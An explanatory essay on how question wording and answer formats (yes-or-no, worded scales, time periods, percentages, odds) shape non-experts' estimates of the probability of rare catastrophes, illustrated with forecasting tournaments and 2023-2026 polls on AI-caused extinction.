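# Asking non-forecasters for the probability of rare catastrophes: question formats, their reliability, and what the answers say about AI risk

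## What does it mean to ask a non-forecaster for the probability of a rare catastrophe?

Surveys of catastrophic risk ask people how likely it is that nuclear war, a pandemic, artificial intelligence or some other cause will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Pollsters ask the general public, and researchers ask company executives and the scientists who work on the technology concerned. Journalists and officials then quote the results, usually as a single percentage. Most respondents have never had to estimate such a probability before, and their answers depend heavily on the form of the question. To interpret the results, readers need some idea of what a probability means when it describes a person's opinion, and of how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

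### Probability without a track record

Many familiar probabilities come from counting. A statistician can estimate the chance that lightning will kill a person in the United States by dividing deaths by people. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who studies forecasting, puts that chance at roughly 1 in 300,000 in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and could not have happened in any past that left people to count it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) discusses this problem under the name "anthropic shadow". However high the danger was, survivors would find no extinction in their past.

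A record without a disaster is weak evidence of low risk, even for disasters that leave witnesses. Beard and colleagues imagine an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year and a century of data. The chance that the century contains no strike is about 67%, and in that case an analyst who relied on the count of past strikes would set the risk too low.

A probability of extinction therefore has to be a subjective probability rather than a frequency. It is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person expects the event. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied the idea to betting. If a ticket pays £1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 2p, your probability for the event is 2%. Betting on extinction is a problem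 because nobody would be left to collect. The usual solution is to use the price a person considers fair, whether or not they would ever bet.

Survey respondents go through no such process. They read a sentence or two and type a number, and it is far from clear that the number reflects a belief they already held. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a long-known instability in how people treat near-zero probabilities. They give them too much weight when a question draws attention to them, and otherwise tend to ignore them. Subjective judgement is nonetheless hard to avoid, since Beard and colleagues reviewed the published attempts to quantify such dangers and found that every source dealing with AI relied on it at least partly.

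### Why one outcome cannot settle the matter

Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 in 100 and a colleague puts it at 1 in 10,000. If people are still here in 2100, that will barely help us choose between the estimates. The researcher gave survival a probability of 99% and the colleague gave it 99.99%, so the evidence favours the colleague by a ratio of only about 1.01 to 1. Even if extinction could repeat, more trials would help only slowly. An event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 10,000 independent trials.

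Forecasting researchers normally grade people with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really think. The best known is the Brier score. In the version where higher is better, a forecast *p* earns −2(*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is *p\**, the average score for a forecast of *p* is 2(*p* − *p\**)² below the best possible. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that this creates a problem when *p\** is very small. Someone who calls the event impossible loses only 2*p\**² on average, and so beats anyone whose forecast is more than twice the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of zero scores better on average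 than a forecast of 0.3%. That true probability is comparable to estimates for a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before its disaster.

A logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, removes that oddity. Anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the score for existential risks for this reason. It still can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

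Waiting for a disaster and then looking back for whoever predicted it doesn't help either, because someone who predicts disaster every year will look prescient in the year it comes. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) proves that if judges look only at the cases in which an extreme event occurred, forecasters do best by overstating its probability.

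When there are no outcomes to score against, researchers can grade forecasters on how well they predict the answers of other, proven forecasters. Karger and his co-workers call this reciprocal scoring. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger describes a test with 1,500 members of the public. A third had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for matching a panel of proven forecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. But the questions in that test had answers within a short time, so the result only indirectly supports using the method for extinction.

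### Coherence, stability and calibration

Because the ordinary test is unavailable, we have to judge the quality of an answer in other ways. Coherence means that a person's answers follow the rules of probability. Stability is how consistently a person gives the same answer when asked again. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events that someone gives a 10% probability should occur.

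Under the betting definition, a person whose probabilities are incoherent can be made to lose money whatever happens. Take a respondent who gives AI-caused extinction a 5% probability by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The 2100 question has a later horizon, meaning the date by which the event must happen to count, so it covers everything in the 2050 question and its probability cannot be lower. A bookmaker could sell this respondent a ticket for 5p that pays £1 if extinction happens by 2050, and buy one from them for 3p that pays £1 if it happens by 2100. The bookmaker keeps the 2p difference in every case. If extinction comes by 2050, the two payouts cancel. If it comes between 2050 and 2100, the bookmaker also collects £1, and otherwise neither ticket pays. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and only people with incoherent probabilities are open to one.

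An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a woman puts her chance of dying by lightning at 3% and her chance of dying some other way at 97%, and gives the same figures a month later. Her answers are coherent and stable, but her figure for lightning is about 9,000 times too high. Her neighbour's answers, 1 in 200,000 one month and 1 in 400,000 the next, are less stable but much more accurate.

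We can tell that the woman is wrong only because the death rate is known. Extinction has no known rate, so we can check only whether people's answers are coherent and stable. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that logical checks are most valuable where accuracy is hard to observe. If a respondent contradicts himself, at least one of his numbers must be wrong, but answering "40%" every month is very little evidence that 40% is right.

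### Who is answering

A non-forecaster here is a respondent with no training in giving probabilities and no scored record of doing so. Most members of the public, executives and subject experts are non-forecasters. Years of work on neural networks, for example, give no practice in telling a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%. Beard and colleagues note that a few hours of basic training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but that few people who have published estimates of existential risk mention having had any.

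A superforecaster is someone with an exceptional record of scored forecasts. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants predicted events such as foreign elections and protests over the following year or two. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, one participant's account of a newer test of forecasting skill, it takes on the order of 100 separate questions to tell forecasters apart reliably.

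It is uncertain how far that skill carries over to extinction. Karger says most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. In 2022 he and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for a range of disasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's later check on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

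The AI experts gave a 3% probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimate. For extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record contains past events to count, both groups gave about 0.004%. This is some evidence that the experts don't simply give higher probabilities for everything.

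### Which event, and in what form

The tournament asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. For AI by 2100, the experts gave a 12% probability of catastrophe and 3% of extinction, while the superforecasters gave 2% and 0.38%, so confusing the two events changes the estimate by a factor of four or five. Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier work had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction.

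Poll questions rarely get that care, and some cover much more than extinction. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people who attended a Harvard event about a book on AI and extinction gave a median probability of 70% for "extinction or severe disempowerment", assuming that AI development goes on unimpeded. Few other surveys ask about that outcome, and few draw on such an audience.

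The verb in a question can matter as much as the definition. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can honestly answer yes to "Could AI cause human extinction?" because the question is only about possibility. "Will AI cause human extinction?" is about what the person expects, so even someone who fears a 20% chance should answer no. Nearly all the probabilities that matter for policy lie between one in a billion and 20%.

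The format is the form in which the answer must be given. Here are the five main ones, each applied to the same event.

| Format | Sample question | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Yes; no |
| Worded scale | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? | Very unlikely; unlikely; about as likely as not; likely; very likely |
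| Time period | When, if ever, will AI cause human extinction? | Before 2050; from 2050 to 2100; after 2100; never |
| Percentage | What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? | A number from 0 to 100 |
| Odds | Complete the sentence: "There is a 1 in X chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100." | A value for X |

Some of these formats are very coarse at the low end. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses "exceptionally unlikely" for everything from 0 to 1%. *Words or Numbers* (2025) represented that phrase with a single number, 1%, the top of the range. Percentages can be nearly as coarse. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave respondents a guide that explained 0%, 50% and 100%, and described everything below 50% only as more likely not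 to occur than to occur. Someone who rounds to whole percentages would give 0% both to an impossible event and to a fair coin landing heads eight times in a row, which has a 1 in 256 chance.

### Percentages, odds and orders of magnitude

Dividing 100 by a percentage gives the X in "1 in X", so 1% is 1 in 100, 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, and 0.0001% is 1 in a million.

On a percentage scale, 1 in a million looks almost the same as 1%, because they differ by less than one percentage point. For most purposes, though, the ratio matters more. With a world population of about eight billion, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 1 in a million chance means 8,000. Differences between small probabilities are therefore usually measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and 1% is four orders of magnitude above 1 in a million. Specialists' estimates can differ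 by this much or more. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Percentage points still matter to someone with a fixed target, such as keeping a risk below 5%, and Karger advises choosing the measure according to how the number will be used.

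Arithmetic gives no reason to expect different answers from a percentage question and an odds question, since 2% and 1 in 50 are the same number. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, warned that if a person's beliefs broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", which Ramsey called absurd. Yet when the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages. When the same people answered in odds, after seeing a list of reference events (events of known probability, such as death by lightning), the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

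## What do yes-or-no questions and worded scales measure?

In most polls about AI and extinction, respondents answer in words, either yes or no or a phrase such as "significant risk", and the pollster publishes the share of people who gave each answer. That share can be mistaken for a probability because both are percentages. If 42% of a sample say yes to "Could AI destroy humanity?", we still know very little about how likely any of them thinks that is.

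### The threshold model

Suppose each person has a subjective probability *p* for the event and a threshold *t*, and says yes if *p* is greater than *t*. The share who say yes is then the share of people whose probability is above their own threshold, and the pollster doesn't observe either value.

Suppose everyone in two publics has a threshold of 1% for saying yes. In the first, 42% of people give the event a probability of 2% and the rest give it 0%, so the average probability is 0.42 × 2% = 0.84%. In the second, 42% give it 60% and the rest give it 0.5%, so the average is 0.42 × 60% + 0.58 × 0.5%, or about 25.5%. In both polls, 42% say yes, although the averages differ by a factor of about 30.

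Thresholds can also differ from person to person. In a third public, everyone puts the probability at exactly 2%, but 42% of people have a threshold of 1% for saying yes and the rest have a threshold of 10%. The poll again finds that 42% say yes, although people disagree only about how high the probability must be to justify that answer.

Even if we know that people say yes when their probability is above 1%, a 42% yes rate only narrows the public's average probability to between 0.42% and about 42.6%, a hundredfold range. The average would be lowest if every yes-sayer were barely above 1% and everyone else were at zero, and highest if every yes-sayer were at 100% and everyone else were at 1%.

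More questions with stated thresholds would quickly narrow the range in which the average probability could lie. The average is the area under the curve *S*(*t*), the share of people whose probability is above *t*, as *t* runs from 0 to 1. Each yes-or-no question with a stated threshold gives one point on that curve. If 42% of people put the chance above 1%, 20% put it above 10%, and 5% put it above 50%, the average must lie between about 4.2% and 15.3%. Pollsters rarely state a threshold. Respondents choose their own, and the wording of the question pushes it up or down.

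### "Could", "likely" and "if"

The word "could" sets the threshold for a yes close to zero. News reports of a 2023 Yale poll of chief executives used the phrase "has the potential to", which is even weaker as a forecast because it describes what the technology is capable of rather than what will happen. Someone can think that the world's nuclear arsenals have the potential to end civilisation and still put the chance that they will do so this century at one in a thousand.

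"Likely" implies a much higher probability, perhaps around 50% for people who take the word at face value, and correspondingly fewer people choose it. In a poll in May and June 2026, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, according to Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

Some pollsters attach a condition to the question. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, half of Americans rated serious harm to humanity as very likely if developers build advanced AI "without proper safeguards". To turn that answer into an overall probability, we would also need to know how likely people think it is that the safeguards will be missing. Someone who gives harm an 80% chance without safeguards, no chance with them, and a 10% chance that developers leave them out has an overall probability of 8%.

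The event in the question can be very broad. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving the development of weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples, and 63% of adults said yes. Anyone who has read about one case of AI-assisted blackmail ought to say yes, whatever they think about extinction. The examples also mean that respondents don't have to think of a danger themselves.

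### Agreement and "don't know"

Some people agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence, or agreement bias. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes an experiment in which one group of Americans heard the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group heard the reverse. Close to 60% agreed with each statement.

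Agreement bias distorts poll results most when few people hold the view. If a fraction *a* of the sample says yes to everything and the true share is *S*, the pollster records *a* + (1 − *a*)*S*. With *a* at 10%, a true share of 42% becomes about 48%, a tolerable error, but a true share of 2% becomes about 12%. Jokers and careless readers also inflate small shares. In 2013 Public Policy Polling, an American firm, found that 4% of voters said yes when asked whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world.

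One remedy is to state both sides in the question. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and it reverses the order of the first two options for some respondents. In June 2026, 9% were more excited, 52% more concerned and 37% equally both. If Pew had asked only whether people were concerned, the 52% and the 37% could all have said yes, for a total of 89%, while a question only about excitement could have reached 46% by combining the 9% and the 37%. Pew's question is not about extinction, but it shows how much a one-sided question can add to a result even when everyone answers honestly.

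Poll results also depend on how the question treats people with no opinion. George Bishop and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), asked residents of Cincinnati about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such act existed, but about a third of them gave an opinion anyway. Many people will also give an opinion on a topic they have never considered if the pollster offers only two answers. The sheet for a June 2026 poll by CBS News (2026) lists only yes and no as answers to whether there is intelligent life on other planets, and the 2,023 adults split 63% to 37%.

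Demand Progress did offer "unsure", and 20% chose it. If the pollster had dropped those people and recalculated, the share who said yes would have risen from 63% to 79% without any change in public opinion.

"Don't know" is especially hard to interpret when the event is rare. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is about 3% has a definite opinion, but may answer "don't know" because neither yes nor no expresses it well. Pollsters count that person together with people who answer "don't know" because they have never thought about the matter.

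### What number does a probability word stand for?

Worded scales in effect replace the single private threshold of a yes-or-no question with several. A person can choose "unlikely" or "moderate risk" rather than a bare yes, but each respondent decides where "small" ends and "moderate" begins, and people decide very differently.

In 1951, Sherman Kent's office at the CIA wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year. Kent, an early leader of the agency's intelligence analysis, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls asking the colleagues who had written and approved the phrase with him what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

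The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten studied the same problem in the laboratory. In *Consistency in Interpretation of Probabilistic Phrases* (1985), they had people rank a list of such phrases from least to most probable, and repeat the task later. Each person's ranking was fairly stable over time, but different people ranked the phrases differently. If people disagreed only about the numbers, a pollster could still conclude that those who chose a stronger phrase saw a greater danger. Because they also disagree about the order, that conclusion is unsafe for phrases that are close together.

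In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues went on to measure how vague the words are. They showed people pairs of spinners, each with a visible chance of landing on a colour, and asked which one a given phrase described better, and by how much. From the answers they drew a curve for each person and phrase, showing how well the phrase fits every probability from 0 to 1. Most phrases covered a wide range of probabilities, the curves for neighbouring phrases overlapped, and the curves for the same phrase differed from person to person. The same respondent could therefore describe an unchanged belief with either of two phrases.

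Even explicit definitions, such as the numerical ranges of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, help readers less than one might expect. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability the panel intended. The volunteers' numbers were too close to the middle of the scale, even when they could consult the panel's definitions. They did better when the sentence gave the range next to the phrase.

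For extinction, the drift towards the middle matters mostly at the low end of the scale. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 20% is off by a factor of 4 if the writer meant 5%, and by a factor of 2,000 if the writer meant 1 in 10,000. Ordinary worded scales have no phrase that distinguishes 5% from 1 in 10,000.

### Does the size of the disaster change the word?

People also take the same word to mean different probabilities in different contexts. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), asked people to put numbers on the phrases in medical forecasts. People gave higher numbers when they thought the condition was common, and its seriousness also affected their answers. Serious conditions tend to be rare, so the two effects work in opposite directions and are hard to separate.

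Adam Harris and Adam Corner's *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011) varied how bad an outcome was while keeping its underlying frequency the same. People gave the same probability phrase a higher number when the outcome was worse.

One explanation is that listeners think the speaker is being tactful. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked people to imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop either insomnia or deafness. People gave deafness the higher probability, partly because they took "possibly" as a gentle way of breaking bad news and corrected for it.

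Participants in these experiments read a word and supplied a number, whereas a poll respondent starts with a belief and picks a word. The experiments therefore don't show that severity makes poll results on extinction too high. If "moderate" suggests a higher number for extinction than for rain, a person who believes the chance of extinction is 5% might choose a weaker word than they would for a 5% chance of rain.

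The word "risk" may have the opposite effect, because in ordinary use it covers the size of the harm as well as its chance. Most people would call a 1% chance of a plane crash a very serious risk but would ignore a 1% chance of rain. A respondent who calls extinction a "significant risk" may therefore have 1% or 60% in mind, and we can't tell which from the word alone. This affects how we should read the most widely quoted poll of 2026.

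### The polls of September 2026

Several American pollsters asked about AI within about two weeks of one another in September 2026, after alarming news. An Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to cooperate in slowing development.

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant", and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so gave none of these answers.

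CBS News reported on 18 September, in *Will AI harm humans?*, that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed two days later, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of the month, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

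| Poll | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain; 20% significant; 26% moderate; 22% very small or none |
| CBS News | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
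| Quinnipiac University | Whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned; 35% somewhat; 14% not so concerned; 11% not at all |

The two results of 73% are a coincidence. A person can fear for human survival and still think the companies are doing all they can, or think the companies are careless but expect nothing worse than a wave of fraud. CBS's phrase "harm people" is broader than either question, because a single injury would count.

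Of the four, only the Politico poll comes close to asking for a probability, so the table below shows an attempt to convert its answers into one. Kent proposed that "almost certain" should mean about 93%, and two of the three rows use that figure. The rows use different numbers for the other words and count everyone else as zero.

| "Almost certain" | "Significant" | "Moderate" | Average probability |
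|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 50% | 20% | 31% |
| 93% | 5% | 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 3% |

The wording allows for the last row, strange as it may look. People can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, in the sense that it is possible, while putting the chance of its happening at 10%. Others no doubt meant that they expect it to happen. The scale mixes a phrase about certainty with words about the size of a risk, and respondents had to interpret the mixture themselves. Their answers are compatible with an average of 3% and with an average of 31%.

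The poll's margin of error, 2.2 percentage points, doesn't capture any of this, because it allows only for chance differences in which adults Public First reached. Anadolu and Landymore both describe the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk as about two-thirds, which is outside that margin.

Headline writers then took the result further. Politico described the 63% as people who see "a real possibility" of AI destroying humanity, in a passage quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Common Dreams used the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore's headline described the same people as "terrified". The published answers are about the size of the risk, and someone can rate a risk as moderate without fearing it.

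The gap between parties also needs careful interpretation. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Harris voters may think extinction is more probable, but they may also have a lower threshold for calling a risk moderate, perhaps because Trump has played down the danger and his supporters are reluctant to use a word that sounds like disagreement. The same share of each group, 17%, chose "almost certain".

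Quinnipiac's scale is even further from a probability. How concerned people are depends on how likely they think the event is, how bad it would be, how soon they expect it and how much they have been reading about it. Extinction would be so bad that people could justify answering "very concerned" at almost any probability. The words "could", "potentially" and "threaten" each make concern a little easier to justify, since human survival can be threatened without extinction following. The question also doesn't specify the cause. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

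There is some evidence that answers to concern questions reflect a general feeling about AI. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about concern over AI in general, and 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. In September the question was about human survival, a far more extreme matter, and again 38% were very concerned. If people had been judging the chance of extinction, we might expect fewer of them to choose the top answer. The comparison is loose, because six months of frightening news came between the polls and may have raised the later figure. General feeling also follows politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a growing gap between liberals and conservatives since 2023.

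### Asking without a list

All these pollsters brought up AI themselves. In Britain in the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities instead let people name the threats. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) describes the online survey, which gave 1,452 adults three blank spaces for the things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the replies into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. After weighting the sample to match the adult population, they estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI or robots. Climate change came first at 58%, then nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Cosmic events such as asteroids, which specialists consider among the least likely causes, reached 25%.

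A year earlier, YouGov had let people choose up to three causes from a list, and about 17% picked AI. The list seems to have nearly doubled the figure for AI but lowered the figure for climate change, which only 38% picked. Elsey and Moss point out that nearly everyone in their survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average. That should have lowered every figure in the YouGov poll, so the higher figure for AI stands out.

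They suggest two reasons. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. In the first case, the list creates part of the opinion the pollster reports. In the second, it reveals an opinion people already had. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

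Format alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the 9% and the Politico poll's 63%. The surveys cover different countries, and two years of rapid AI progress and public warnings separate them. Many more people would probably name AI unprompted now.

An open question with three spaces for answers also sets a threshold, because a cause must rank in the respondent's top three to be listed. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction will leave it out if three other causes seem more likely. Someone who thinks nothing will cause extinction within a century may still write "robots" to fill the last space. Elsey and Moss acknowledge that their results show which dangers people see, not how likely people think those dangers are. When Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was about 15%, though the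 most common was around 1%.

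## What happens when people are asked to choose a time period?

Time-period questions, with answers such as "within 5 years", "within 10 years" and "never", seem to give the pollster dates that yes-or-no questions don't. The best-known example about AI comes from a June 2023 meeting of American chief executives, and the figure that made the news was 42%.

### The Yale poll

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, holds summits for chief executives and polls the people who attend. At an online summit that June, 119 of them answered a question about AI destroying humanity. CNN first reported the results, in Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. Eight percent said it could happen in five years, 34% said ten, and 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". The 58% must be 69 people, which leaves 50 for the other two answers, and the 8% must have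 been nine or ten executives.

The exact wording is harder to establish. Sonnenfeld's team published some of its other questions, including one about which part of a business AI had the greatest potential to transform, quoted in Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*. But the team only paraphrased the question about humanity, reporting that 42% said AI "could potentially destroy humanity within a decade". CNN reported their answer as AI "has the potential to destroy humanity" in five to ten years. *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, in the trade magazine Chief Executive, reported that 58% were "not worried about the potential" for this and 42% "expected it might" happen. All three accounts use "potential" or "potentially", so the question very probably did too. The executives most likely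 had three answers to choose from: five years, ten years, and an option combining "never" with "not worried".

A paraphrase of a survey question is a poor substitute for its text, as another question from the same event shows. CNN reported that 42% thought the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated and 58% thought it was not. Chief Executive seems to describe the same result in reverse, reporting that 42% agreed AI could have catastrophic implications. If CNN is right, and the same 119 people answered both questions, at least 16% of them said both that the catastrophe is not overstated and that the destruction of humanity will never happen or does not worry them. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or they may have been choosing quickly between answers that didn't fit.

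None of these accounts includes a probability, and the word "potential" is so weak that an executive who put the ten-year chance at one in a thousand and one who put it at 50% could both truthfully choose "ten years". Events also can't prove the answers wrong. If humanity is still here when the five years end in June 2028, or when the ten years end in June 2033, the executives can say that the potential existed and people dealt with it.

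The last option also combines a belief about the world ("never") with a state of mind ("not worried"), and a person can easily have one without the other. Someone who expects AI to be capable of ending humanity in 40 years, but thinks engineers will have it under control, isn't worried, yet doesn't believe the answer is "never".

### From "potential" to "will"

Most reporters kept the numbers but changed the verb. Taylor (2023), in Fortune's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, kept "potential" in the text, but the headline described the executives as afraid. *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity*, from the technology site Gizmodo, states a forecast in its headline and gives a deadline of a decade in its first sentence. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune turned the percentage into a headcount in *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade*, although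 the number of people was 50, and its opening line also said the executives believe AI will destroy humanity.

News coverage also changed the dates. CNN and Fortune used "five to ten years from now" in their headlines, which means between 2028 and 2033, but the executives who chose "five years" presumably meant by 2028. "This decade" ordinarily means by 2030, three years before the end of the period that most of the 42% picked.

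Sonnenfeld had told CNN that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". Two weeks later, Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues (2023), in *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators*, complained that the press had "seized upon" the 42% and ignored the variety of the executives' views. They also reported that 71% of the executives thought their own businesses were investing too little in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% of the sample believed both that AI could destroy humanity within ten years and that their company should spend more on it. Those opinions are easier to reconcile if "could potentially" meant a remote possibility than if the 42% were predicting the end of the world.

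### How the list of answers shapes the choice

Executives in the Yale survey had no option between ten years and never. Anyone who thought AI might become dangerous in 2045 had to choose an earlier date or say it never would. Adding "within 25 years" and "within 100 years" would have given these people a suitable answer, but we can't tell whether they chose an earlier date or "never" without it.

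A list of answers also influences people who do have a suitable option. In *Response Scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. About half saw a list that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The others saw a list that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". With the first list, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% with the second.

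Schwarz argues that people treat the list as information. They assume that the researcher knows what is normal and has put it in the middle, and they place themselves in relation to it. The list is likely to matter more for the date of human extinction than for television viewing, which people can at least try to remember. On the Yale list, "ten years" would have looked like the moderate answer because it fell between "five years" and "never". If the options had been "50 years", "500 years" and "never", 50 years would have been the alarmist choice.

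The same thing happens when people give probabilities. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often each of several causes is to blame when a car won't start. Given six named causes and "everything else", people assigned about 8% to "everything else". The researchers then removed three of the named causes for another group. If people had moved the probability of those causes to "everything else", its share would have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

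Craig Fox and Robert Clemen named the general pattern *partition dependence*, because the answer depends on how the researcher divides up the possibilities. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they proposed that people start by giving every option equal probability and then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. Across five studies, they found the effect for separate events and for ranges of a quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others, showed it too. This is a problem for questions about extinction, because even the best-informed respondents know little that would help them answer.

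We can put the idea into a simple formula. Suppose a list has *n* options, and *k* of them fall within the next ten years. Let *p* be what the respondent believes about the next ten years, and *w* the weight that the equal split keeps in the final answer, from 0 to 1. The stated probability is then

*w* × *k*/*n* + (1 − *w*) × *p*.

A respondent with no view has a *w* of 1 and spreads belief evenly. The table compares that person with one who believes the chance is 2% but gives the equal split a weight of 30%.

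| Options on the list | Stated chance within 10 years, no view | Stated chance within 10 years, 2% belief |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years; later or never | 50% | 16% |
| Within 5 years; 5 to 10 years; later or never | 67% | 21% |
| Within 5 years; 5 to 10 years; 10 to 50 years; after 50 years; never | 40% | 13% |

For the person with no view, splitting "within 10 years" into two options raises the total from 50% to 67%, although both lists cover the same possibilities. The second respondent's total stays far above 2%, because for a rare event, spreading probability equally across the options contributes far more to the answer than the belief does. The same bias would distort the answer only modestly if the respondent's true belief were 40%.

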